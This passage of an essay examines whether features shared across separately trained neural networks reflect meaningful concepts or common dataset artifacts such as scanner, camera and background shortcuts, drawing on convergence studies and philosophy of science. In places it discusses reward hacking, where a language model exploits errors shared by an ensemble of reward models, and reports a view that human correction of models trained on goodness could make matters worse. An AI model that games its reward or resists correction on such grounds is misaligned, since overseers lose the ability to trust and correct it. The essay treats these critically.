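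*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) links this sensitivity to correlations in the training data. The football photographs discussed earlier are a real example. In a very large collection of captioned web pictures, those about football tended to have longer focal lengths than those about plots of land. The paper measures such associations with Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 for a perfect match. For JPEG settings and object classes, it was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version. Both values are small, but networks of four architectures were consistently more sensitive to such traces after training on the larger version.

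The two versions of ImageNet differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. They recompressed each picture using its class's setting with probability $p$, and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the recompressed pictures.

When $p$ was zero, a probe could barely recover the setting from the network's representations. As $p$ rose, the probe became more accurate and the setting interfered more with object recognition. The network also encoded more about resizing and the camera's make, neither of which the researchers had linked to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel-level traces in general.

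The pattern also held for networks trained on captioned pictures. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures in which the link between topic and camera settings was strong (Cramér's V of 0.396), natural (0.255) or weak (0.166). Camera type interfered most with recognition in networks trained on the set with the strong link.

Two networks can encode an artifact similarly in their early layers but differently in their later ones. Every ResNet-50 that Stojnić and colleagues examined encoded JPEG settings well by the end of the second of its five blocks of layers. This information then faded in the deeper blocks of the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, but kept increasing in the one trained with a strong link between JPEG settings and classes.

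The artifacts a model learns also depend on its training recipe. Random blurring during training reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced sensitivity to both by a large factor. Many separately trained networks may therefore share a sensitivity to camera traces partly because they were trained with similar recipes that left those traces intact.

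No single training objective avoids artifacts in every domain. Networks trained with captions retained the most camera information among those for ordinary photographs, but BIFOLD lists models trained with text reports among the most robust tissue models. One plausible explanation is that the subjects people describe in captions are linked to how they photograph them, while a pathologist's report describes the disease and not the scanner.

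A model can also learn traces without training on any photographs. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after saving them all with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real pictures. The generator had probably reproduced traces from its own training data, so two models with no training pictures in common could still share an artifact.

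Independently trained networks can all learn the same artifact even when it is rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern to a few pictures of one class and trained five networks from different random starts. The networks learned to link a strong noise pattern to the class from one to three altered pictures among at least 50,000. Patterns spread over many pixels generally had a stronger effect than small ones, as we would expect if redundancy makes a feature easier to learn.

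### Mistakes that models share

If models share shortcuts, they should also make the same mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most answers anyway, so we have to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a statistic called Cohen's kappa for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

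Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share we would expect if their errors were independent. If two networks are each right on 80 percent of pictures, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90, $\kappa$ is 0.69.

Geirhos and colleagues found that convolutional networks made remarkably similar errors regardless of architecture, but that the networks' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict.

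Two networks can make the same errors without sharing shortcuts, because some pictures are harder than others. Suppose both always classify half the pictures correctly and are right 60 percent of the time on the other half, with independent errors. Each is right 80 percent of the time overall, and they agree on 76 percent of pictures, so $\kappa$ is 0.25 even though all they share is which pictures are hard. If the pictures were hard for everyone, people would tend to fail on them too, so the comparison with people implies that the networks share some difficulty that people don't have. That difficulty could be a missing ability, such as recognising blurred outlines, rather than an artifact.

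The reverse inference is also unreliable. The hundred runs of BERT described earlier made many of the same mistakes on ordinary test pairs but differed widely in how much they relied on word overlap.

Language models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

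If two models each pick a wrong answer at random on a four-option question, they will pick the same one a third of the time. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If both models make three quarters of their errors on the same option and split the rest evenly between the other two, they will match 59 percent of the time when both are wrong, even if their errors are independent. An agreement rate of 60 percent could therefore come entirely from some options being more tempting than others.

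Models may choose the same option marked wrong because of an artifact, such as the option's length, or because it reflects a common misconception. The option may also be correct and the answer key wrong. Faulty questions make up a larger share of the best models' recorded errors, because those models get most of the other questions right. Correlated errors are a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another, whatever their cause, but we can't infer from them how much of the agreement comes from artifacts.

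### Reward models and the limits of averaging

The cause is easier to identify in reward models. Developers train these models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use them to train language models. If the people comparing answers tend to choose longer ones, a reward model can learn to score length instead of quality.

One proposed safeguard is to train several reward models and average their scores. Suppose each model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The variance of the average error over $k$ models is then

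$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

If $c$ is 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the variance by 36 percent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40 percent, because averaging doesn't remove the errors that the models share.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that reward models sometimes make the same kind of error even when they come from separate pretraining runs. The paper tested ensembles of reward models as a defense against reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores without giving better answers. Ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in the final stage of training, but the language model still learned to exploit the errors that all the members shared.

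The reward models in the ensemble had all learned from the same human judgements, so pretraining them separately could not remove a bias in those judgements. A longer answer may be more complete, so length is not purely an artifact. It becomes a shortcut when a reward model scores an answer higher for extra words that add nothing.

### Shared features that match human vision

Other experiments support the opposite conclusion, that most of what models share is what people also recognise. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. Each dimension is a direction in which a network's representations of pictures vary. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging.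 Keeping only fewer than ten of each network's most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, investigated what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 162 networks 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and summarised each network's similarities between photographs with 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list $w$ of scores, one per photograph, so a dimension for animals would give high scores to photographs of animals. The researchers paired every dimension with a counterpart $w'_j$ in each of the other 161 networks and averaged the matches:

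$$u = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{j=1}^{161} \cos^2(w, w'_j).$$

Scores are corrected for chance, so 1 means that the dimension recurs perfectly in every network and 0 means that it recurs no more than chance would predict. The highest score was 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed only up to 0.84, so the highest score was 64 percent of the realistic maximum.

Volunteers then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 dimensions. They saw no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 percent of the most universal ones. In 80 percent of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, sometimes along with a similar appearance.

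The universal dimensions also predicted people's judgements better. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted the choice 42 percent of the time and the less universal half 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Networks with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the part of a macaque's brain that responds to objects. No single choice of architecture, training data or objective explained which networks had more of these dimensions.

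This is good evidence that convergence does not consist mainly of shortcuts. If the networks had converged mostly on compression traces or strange textures, people would have found the shared dimensions harder to interpret. The untrained control networks scored near zero, which also shows that the agreement comes from training.

But the test could miss artifacts that varied little among the photographs, which were centred on everyday objects, because such artifacts would hardly affect the dimensions. Volunteers could also mistake a grouping by background for a grouping by object. If a network grouped cows by the grass around them, volunteers would see 64 cows and report a shared object. Agreement with brains doesn't rule this out, because people and macaques see the grass too.

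The shared dimensions are only part of each network. Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much less accurately the remaining ones described which photographs the network represents as similar. Removing a shared dimension reduced accuracy no more than removing one peculiar to that network. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) had earlier compared a network trained to classify photographs with human judgements. It found many interpretable dimensions in the network, but they were mainly visual, while people's were mainly about meaning.

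In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied model metamers, which are artificial pictures or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer of a network as natural ones do. They made each metamer by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activity matched. The network responded to a metamer of a cow photograph, for example, as it did to the photograph itself, but people often could not recognise the metamer at all when it came from a late layer.

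Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too. The ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Each network therefore seems to ignore some differences that people and other networks respond to, and agreement across networks is a useful sign of agreement with people.

Feather and colleagues' results make it less likely that networks share all their departures from human vision, but they don't rule out shared artifacts. Metamers show which details of a picture a network ignores, and networks that ignore different details could still share a shortcut, such as relying on grass to recognise cows. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied are a clear case of features that several architectures use and people can't see.

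### How much of the convergence is due to shortcuts?

No study yet gives a single figure for the share of shortcuts among the features that models have in common, and the available numbers measure different things. About a fifth of the most universal dimensions had no shared concept behind them, according to the volunteers' labels. We can't treat that fifth as the share of shortcuts, because a purely visual dimension such as roundness may be a reliable guide to an object, and a dimension labelled "animals" may depend partly on backgrounds. De Jong and colleagues found that the medical centre outweighed the cancer type in nine of ten models, but they compared only two chosen features, so their result doesn't measure the rest of what the models share.

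The answer would also depend on the images used. A hospital's signature, for example, would show up only in a collection from several hospitals. Researchers can count only the artifacts they have thought to label, and even a complete list would not show which ones the networks use as shortcuts, because many networks represent an artifact without relying on it much. To find the shortcuts, researchers would have to change each shared feature separately and test the networks in settings where its link to the label no longer holds. The studies of hospitals and cameras have done parts of this for a few known artifacts, but nobody has done it for a representative sample of the features that networks share.

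The evidence supports a rough answer for particular cases. For photographs of everyday objects, most of the features that vision networks share most widely correspond to concepts people recognise. For tissue slides, nearly all the models tested also share a strong signature of the hospital the slide came from. The models vary enormously in how much they depend on this signature, and further training reduced it in every model Filiot and colleagues tried.

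## The argument from convergence to meaning, premise by premise

An argument from convergence to meaning has to justify trusting the concepts that vision networks share with people, without also justifying trust in the hospital signatures that tissue models share with one another. The best versions of the argument therefore give reasons to expect that learners will converge on what is real, in addition to counting the models that agree.

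Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards a common representation. First, fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so a model has fewer options as it takes on more tasks. A model that finds dogs by looking for lawns might do well on one collection of photographs, but lawns won't help it judge a dog's age or breed. Second, a larger model is more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if one exists. Third, simplicity bias keeps a large model from settling on a needlessly complicated alternative. Huh and colleagues relate their view to convergent realism, the doctrine in the philosophy of science that successive theories come closer to the truth.

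Wentworth's version starts with a claim about the world: he thinks only certain summaries of it are worth having. In the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that these summaries are roughly discrete, meaning that no natural concept lies arbitrarily close to another. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but two people who both have one won't have slightly different ones. He argues that if concepts weren't discrete in this way, nobody could learn what a word means from a few examples. If he is right, we can identify which concept a network has from a rough match between its feature and a human concept.

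Both versions need four premises:

1. Separately trained learners converge on similar features.
2. The best explanation is structure in their data.
3. That structure belongs to the world, and not to how people gathered the data.
4. Human concepts pick out structure of this kind.

The premises are easy to conflate. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) complain that Huh and colleagues defend five claims without really distinguishing them: that representations share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the shared structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures reality at the most fundamental level. Ramidi and Scharp accept the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three.

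### How far do separate learners converge?

Much of the evidence comes from the comparison of neighbours that Huh and colleagues used, called mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. Suppose a vision model represents $n$ photographs and a language model represents their captions. For each item $i$, we find the $k$ other items that the vision model represents most similarly, $N_k^A(i)$, and the $k$ that the language model represents most similarly, $N_k^B(i)$. The score is the share of neighbours the two sets have in common, averaged over all items:

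$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}.$$

If the three photographs nearest to a photograph of a cow show another cow, a horse and a pasture, and the three captions nearest to its caption describe that second cow, that horse and a barn, the item scores 2/3. With $k$ neighbours and $n$ items, two unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average. Huh and colleagues used 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, so chance would give about 0.01.

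Other measures compare all the similarities at once. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also runs from 0 to 1, and larger networks can score higher on it by luck alone. If two networks each produced $d$ purely random numbers for each of $n$ pictures, their CKA would be about

$$\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}.$$

With 1,024 numbers for each of 1,024 pictures, the similarity score is 0.5 even though the networks have nothing in common. Real representations are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with network width.

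Depth has a similar effect. Researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers to choose from, and two 60-layer networks have 3,600.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, corrects for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures. The researchers recompute the score for many shuffles, including the search for the best layers, and find the level $\tau$ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

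$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

so a raw score of 0.55 counts for only 0.1 if $\tau$ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For nearest-neighbour similarity, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Even within neighbourhoods, the models matched in which items were close together but not in how close they were. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on neighbourhoods and not on a whole geometry. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that shared a whole geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

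Shuffling removes chance agreement but not agreement that comes from an artifact. If a vision model groups photographs by pasture and a language model groups captions by the word "field", the agreement between their groupings is real, and the calibrated score will reflect it.

Nearest neighbours are also a problem in a small collection because there are few candidates. If only two of 1,024 photographs show a car, both models may pair them simply because there is no closer match. In a collection of millions, the vision model can instead find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured what happens as the collection grows.

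| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The lower scores are still far above chance, which for 10 neighbours among 15 million would be less than one in a million. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still agreed strongly when the collection grew in the same way. The agreement between vision and language also held steady when the researchers kept the number of neighbours at 1 percent of the collection, about the same proportion as 10 neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both the agreement measured by the original test and the "local" agreement that survived calibration are about broad categories.

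Short captions might explain the gap, since they leave out most of what a photograph shows. To check, the researchers used a language model to write captions of up to 500 words. Agreement improved, then levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the agreement found between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences between pictures. The figure was only 51 to 58 percent when the researchers ranked every pair of pictures by similarity and compared the rankings.

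*Many to Many Yet Convergent* (2025) is more favourable to Huh and colleagues. It reports that averaging representations over several pictures and several captions of one concept gives much stronger agreement than comparing single pairs. I think the two results are more compatible than their titles suggest, because averaging many pictures of cows removes the pose and the weather and leaves the category. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a sensible way to settle such disputes. It ranks measures of agreement by strictness and uses the ones that a pair of models passes to describe what the pair shares, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict on convergence.

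Vision models agree with one another in fine detail, but some of that agreement may come from artifacts, because they learn from photographs with the same kinds of lenses, compression and framing. Captions rarely mention these, so agreement between vision and language models is less likely to come from them. That agreement is mostly coarse, however, and a caption may well mention the field a cow is standing in. Comparing vision with language models is therefore a good way to filter out camera traces that people can't see, but it works poorly for backgrounds.

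### Shared pressures as a rival explanation

Few researchers now doubt that representations converge to some extent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. The natural explanation is structure in the data, but learners also resemble one another, and this might explain much of the convergence.

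The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which appeared in 2026 as a more modest alternative to Wentworth's, develops this possibility through an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. Their shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look nothing like sharks. On this view, learners likewise arrive at the same abstractions when they have similar data, similar goals and few good solutions to choose from, and the result may change if any of these conditions changes.

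Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Any learner with limited memory gains from compression, and treating an apple as a single object with a position and a speed takes far less information than tracking its atoms. We should therefore expect aliens to have arithmetic and a concept of something like solid objects. Other pressures are narrower. An animal that navigates by sonar will probably group things differently from one that relies on sight, and a system trained on human writing is under pressure to learn whatever distinctions human writers make.

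The hypothesis's main example comes from image classifiers. An adversarial example can make an ordinary classifier report a toaster where we see an apple. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan gave a classifier several copies of each picture at different resolutions and combined its predictions. Fooling the classifier then tended to require changes that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, for example, the attack drew a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. Jie Zhang and colleagues later overcame much of the claimed robustness with stronger attacks, so the match with human vision was far from complete. But the example suggests that how closely a network's concept of "mountain" matches ours depends on how the network takes in pictures as well as on the pictures themselves.

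Readers of the proposal objected that pressures can't be separated from the structure of the world. Wings evolved several times because the laws of physics allow only certain ways to fly, so the pressure to fly can't explain the convergence without the physics. The objection is right about wings but less convincing as a general reply, because the pressures on a network include choices that have no counterpart in the laws of physics, such as how researchers crop pictures during training. Two networks may share a feature because both had to match crops of the same photograph, and matching a different pair of views might have given them a different feature.

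Huh and colleagues themselves mention a pressure of this sort. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on available chips. Both habits could make models more alike, and the first could make them more humanlike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

There is also a dispute about whether similarity depends on the learner. Two colours may lie close together when we describe them by their red, green and blue components and further apart when we describe them by hue, saturation and lightness. If nothing in the world settles which description to use, two networks might form the same groups only because they inherited similar ways of measuring distance. Defenders of natural abstractions answer that information theory doesn't need distances. If each data point comes from one of two sources, that remains true after any smooth,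 reversible distortion of the data, even one that leaves no visible clusters. So a distinction can exist whatever coordinates we choose, though a network may fail to find it if the distortion is severe.

The data must explain a good deal of the convergence, since the untrained networks in the comparison by Mahner and colleagues shared almost nothing. The learners' common pressures help determine which regularities in the data they all pick up. A redundant artifact is a real regularity in the data, and simplicity bias and the matching of crops both tend to favour it. So even if structure in the data explains a shared feature, the feature may still be an artifact.

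### When every learner has the same evidence

The premise that the structure belongs to the world is the hardest to support by comparing models, because the models rarely have separate sources of evidence.

Philosophers of science have long known the general problem. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), William Wimsatt argued that we should trust a result more when several independent methods lead to it, and warned of pseudo-robustness, in which the methods only seem independent. In one of his examples, many mathematical models in biology agreed that natural selection between groups of organisms could matter only in special circumstances. Michael Wade showed in 1978 that this agreement reflected simplifying assumptions the models shared, which worked against group selection.

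Franz Dietrich and Christian List gave the problem a precise form in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004). Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors' errors are independent. In Dietrich and List's model, the jurors all see the same evidence and differ only in how they interpret it. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. If one trial in ten has misleading evidence, the majority of a large jury will be right in about nine trials out of ten, however many more jurors we add.

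Trained networks are much more like these jurors than like Condorcet's. Suppose we think a feature is meaningful with probability 0.7 and otherwise an artifact, and that a network will learn it with probability 0.9 if it is meaningful and 0.8 if it is an artifact. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to make the last two close because artifacts are often easy to learn.

If ten networks learn the feature independently, we multiply the odds by $0.9/0.8$ ten times:

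$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{10} \approx 7.6,$$

which is a probability of 0.88. Now suppose that the data decide the matter, so that either all ten networks learn the feature or none does. The other nine then repeat what the first one told us, and we multiply by $0.9/0.8$ only once. The odds are 2.6 and the probability is 0.72.

| What we observe | Probability that the feature is meaningful |
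|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.70 |
| One network learns it | 0.72 |
| Ten learn it, and the same data fix every outcome | 0.72 |
| Ten learn it, two from each of five independent datasets | 0.81 |
| Ten learn it independently | 0.88 |

A thousand networks trained on the same data would still leave us at 0.72. Real networks fall somewhere in between, since runs of BERT on identical data differed in how much they relied on word overlap. But we should count sources of data before networks.

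Redundancy weakens the argument further. The calculation assumed that networks learn a meaningful feature slightly more often than an artifact, but the order may be reversed if the artifact fills every patch of a photograph and the meaningful feature fills only two. Suppose a network learns the artifact with probability 0.95 and the meaningful feature still with probability 0.9. If ten networks independently learn a feature, the probability that it is meaningful then falls from 0.70 to 0.58, so their agreement is mild evidence against meaning.

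By the same arithmetic, a network trained on differently gathered data can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose ten networks trained on the original data bring the probability that the feature is meaningful to 0.72, as before. We then train one more on data gathered so differently that it would learn the feature with probability 0.1 if the feature were an artifact, and still 0.9 if it were meaningful. If this network learns the feature too, the probability that the feature is meaningful rises to 0.96, which is higher than any number of extra networks trained on the original data could bring it.

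Astronomy comes closer to this than most collections of photographs. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) compares representations of the same objects in two sky surveys that use different filters and differ in sharpness and in how faint an object they can detect. Earlier work had found that agreement between the surveys increases with model size. Quirks of a single telescope are unlikely to explain that, although both surveys were made from Earth in similar kinds of light. The new study found that agreement grows faster with size when researchers first fit a linear map between the two representations using known pairs of objects. Larger models may therefore contain more shared information than comparing nearest neighbours would suggest.

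### What the Platonic derivation assumes about data

Huh and colleagues support their hypothesis with a derivation that seems to bypass shared evidence, since it connects representations directly to events in the world. It concerns contrastive learning, with observations that occur together in place of crops of the same picture. Under their assumptions, the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ in the learned representation approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

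$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This is positive when two things occur together more often than chance would predict. Huh and colleagues then assume that each event produces exactly one observation, from which we could recover the event. Pictures and text would then have the same pattern of co-occurrence as the events behind them, and learners trained on either would converge on it. They show, for example, that colours have a similar arrangement whether we derive it from how colours occur together in pictures or how words occur together in text, and that both arrangements resemble human perception.

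The cow and camel photographs show how sampling can introduce an artifact. Half of the pictures contain cows, half show grass, and the ground matches the animal 95 percent of the time. Cow and grass occur together in 47.5 percent of the pictures, where chance would give 25 percent, so their pointwise mutual information is $\log_2 1.9$, or 0.93 bits. It would be zero if only half of the cows stood on grass. A camera might record every scene perfectly, and the cows in its pictures could still be mostly on grass. The derivation guarantees convergence on the co-occurrences in the data, which match those in the world only if people sampled the world evenly.

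Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't cover observations that lose information, and that two models can't fully converge if one has access to facts the other lacks. They also accept that systems built for a single purpose may use shortcuts or representations "detached from reality". They expect larger models to amplify the biases in their data less and reproduce them more accurately. That wouldn't help if the bias is an artifact of the data. If cows are usually photographed on grass, a model that reproduces this bias accurately still learns to associate cows with grass.

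The best defense of the argument is that diverse training data removes shortcuts. A shortcut that works for one task or dataset should fail on others, so a model trained on everything ought to drop it. This is a reasonable hope for artifacts of a single dataset, but less so for artifacts that all the datasets share. Pooling datasets widens the sample without making it neutral, because "everything" includes only what people chose to record. Satellite images, for example, come from instruments that people designed, at resolutions they picked, and medical scans come with the diagnoses that doctors use.

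Ramidi and Scharp extend the point to things that don't exist. In English text the word "dragon" has neighbours such as "serpent" and "monster". The Portuguese word for a dragon has the corresponding neighbours, and so do pictures of dragons. Since dragons don't exist, this agreement must come from a shared culture. More generally, they suggest that some of the structure models share may reflect conditions on Earth, where people produced all the data, rather than meaning as such.

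A defender could reply that stories about dragons are part of the world too, and that models represent them correctly. That seems fair, but it makes the claim much weaker. Hospitals, scanners and dyes are also part of the world, so a tissue model that identifies the hospital has represented part of the world correctly. If "the world" includes how people made the data, it includes every artifact. The premise is useful only if we can distinguish the subject of the data from the process that recorded it, and we can't do that by checking whether models of the same data agree.

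### Do human concepts pick out the same structure?

Even if a shared feature reflects the world, we might have no word for it, as with the colours that birds see and we don't. The brain-aligned dimensions that networks share give some hope that shared features match human concepts, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that natural latents could help, because simple conditions on one agent's concepts would let us say something about another's. This works only for agents that already make the same predictions, and we would also have to show that the human concept is a natural latent.

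One criticism starts from physics, which ought to be the easiest case for the argument. Galileo's law says that falling bodies have constant acceleration, while Newton's implies that it changes slightly with height, so the two laws are strictly incompatible. "Mass" plays somewhat different roles in Newton's theory and in Einstein's. Temperature is the average energy of moving molecules in a simple gas, but something else in radiation. According to these critics, successive theories give us different concepts that each work at some scale, and models trained on human-scale data will converge on the concepts that work at that scale.

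The criticism is strong against the idea of a single final set of concepts, but much weaker against the claim that people and networks share concepts of human-scale things such as cows and chairs. Wentworth's framework also allows for approximation, and Newton's and Galileo's laws agree very closely near the ground. A concept that works for everything we will ask a model to do may be natural enough, even if physicists replace it at other scales.

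Differences between cultures are more troubling, because people have nearly the same brains. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* described traditional Polynesian navigators, who picture a third island beside the route and track its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it couldn't always have been, because it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had trouble with maps drawn from above. Both methods work well for the same ocean, which suggests that the world offers several good summaries. If it does, convergence among models with similar tools doesn't show that they have found the ones we use.

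Wentworth's discreteness claim is a partial answer. The useful summaries could be few and distinct even though no one uses all of them. If so, we could search a model for the one we want, but we would be giving up the hope that the match will come about by itself.

*Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the evidence for convergence and the mathematics of Huh and colleagues but rejects their Platonic interpretation. It points out that the mathematics is entirely about relations. The measures compare the similarities between pairs of items in each model, and the derivation ends in a statistic about which things occur together. Neither requires an ideal object behind the data. The paper prefers an account from Wittgenstein's later work, in which the members of a category need not share any one property and may only resemble each other in overlapping ways, as relatives do. On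 this account, pictures and words agree because people use them together, under physical constraints, and the pattern of agreement will shift as people's practices change.

In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that the joint distribution of observations might itself be the Platonic reality, with no further world state behind it. This comes close to the relational reading and gives them more room to reply than the title of their hypothesis suggests. The relational reading also accepts that the physical world constrains categories, so it can explain why no human practice groups cows with teaspoons. The two views mainly disagree about what would happen if human practices changed. On the relational reading, if they changed over the next century, models trained then could converge just as strongly on different categories.

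A different objection concerns what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* takes it from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in bad light. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that its response to the horse is a mistake. But the state correlates even better with "dog, or horse in bad light", so correlation alone gives us no reason to call any response a mistake.

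Artifacts make this a practical problem. A unit in our network responds to cows on grass and to empty pasture. It might represent cows and be wrong about the empty pasture, or it might represent pasture and be right both times. We can't settle which by comparing fifty networks with the same unit, because the same ambiguity is present in each.

Many philosophers appeal to function, holding that a state represents whatever its function is to indicate. Ruth Millikan argues that evolution determines this function. Nicholas Shea argues that learning can determine it too, which makes the theory applicable to networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends studying how the rest of a model uses a feature and how that use contributes to success or failure. This is good advice, though function may not resolve the case of the cows. Training strengthened the unit because it helped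 to name cows, and it helped by detecting grass, so we could describe its function as indicating either cows or grass.

### Learned concepts of goodness

The difference between a natural abstraction and a merely convergent one matters most for moral concepts. After talking to models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3, some people have come to believe that models trained on human writing can learn a general and perhaps natural abstraction of goodness. If they are right, handing decisions to such systems is safer, and human attempts to correct them could make matters worse by steering them towards narrower goals.

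The convergent abstraction hypothesis suggests more caution. A model's concept of goodness, like its concept of an apple, may match ours in nearly every ordinary case but diverge when something exploits the remaining differences. An attacker does this with the apple. Further training could do it with goodness, as could the model's own effort to bring about as much good as it can. The model might therefore be good in the situations we have seen, while its judgement of what is good remains a poor target for optimisation. We can't tell from the hypothesis whether a model's concept matches ours fully or only in ordinary cases, and the main concern is that the two look the same until the differences are exploited.

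Goodness is also a less promising candidate than trees. A concept is easier to recover from the world when it depends mostly on the thing it refers to, and our ideas of justice may depend on our history as social primates. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies might have rather different ideas of justice. One reply is that instincts determine what we want, while concepts determine how we sort things, and that we have clear concepts of both selfishness and altruism without fully embodying either. So a model could understand human goodness well without sharing the instincts behind it. But a model that understands goodness may still not be guided by it, and agreement between models is at best evidence of understanding.

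Dataset artifacts can also make convergence falsely reassuring. Models that learn what is good from human ratings may all pick up whatever the raters consistently rewarded, as reward models do with answer length. Their agreement would then look like evidence that they had discovered a moral concept.

### Which premises fail for redundant artifacts

A redundant artifact can satisfy most of the argument, which is why the conclusion is so tempting.

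| Shared feature | Do separate models learn it? | Is it structure in the data? | Does it belong to the subject, apart from how people gathered the data? | Does it match the concept we want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital signature in tissue | Yes | Yes | Mostly not: dyes and scanners produce much of it | No |
| Camera's colour tint | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Grass behind cows | Probably | Yes | Partly: cows do graze, but photographers choose the scene | No, although everyone understands grass |

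The first two premises hold for redundantly encoded spurious features about as well as they do for the outline of a cow. Redundancy even strengthens these premises, because it makes the features easier for every learner to find. The premise about the world fails, but its failure doesn't reduce the agreement between models, so more agreement can't fix it.

Grass is a harder case than the others because it nearly passes every test. The argument from convergence gives the right answer about whether a network's grass detector is meaningful. But it fails when we have labelled the detector "cow", because the four premises don't connect a shared feature to the particular concept we hoped the models would learn.

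## Ways to tell a meaningful abstraction from a shared shortcut

To find out whether a feature labelled "cow" is really a grass detector, we need images of cows without grass or grass without cows. We can find them among photographs from other places or create them by editing. We can also train networks in ways that favour a different feature. All of these methods require some knowledge of what should change and what should stay the same.

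### Changing the environment

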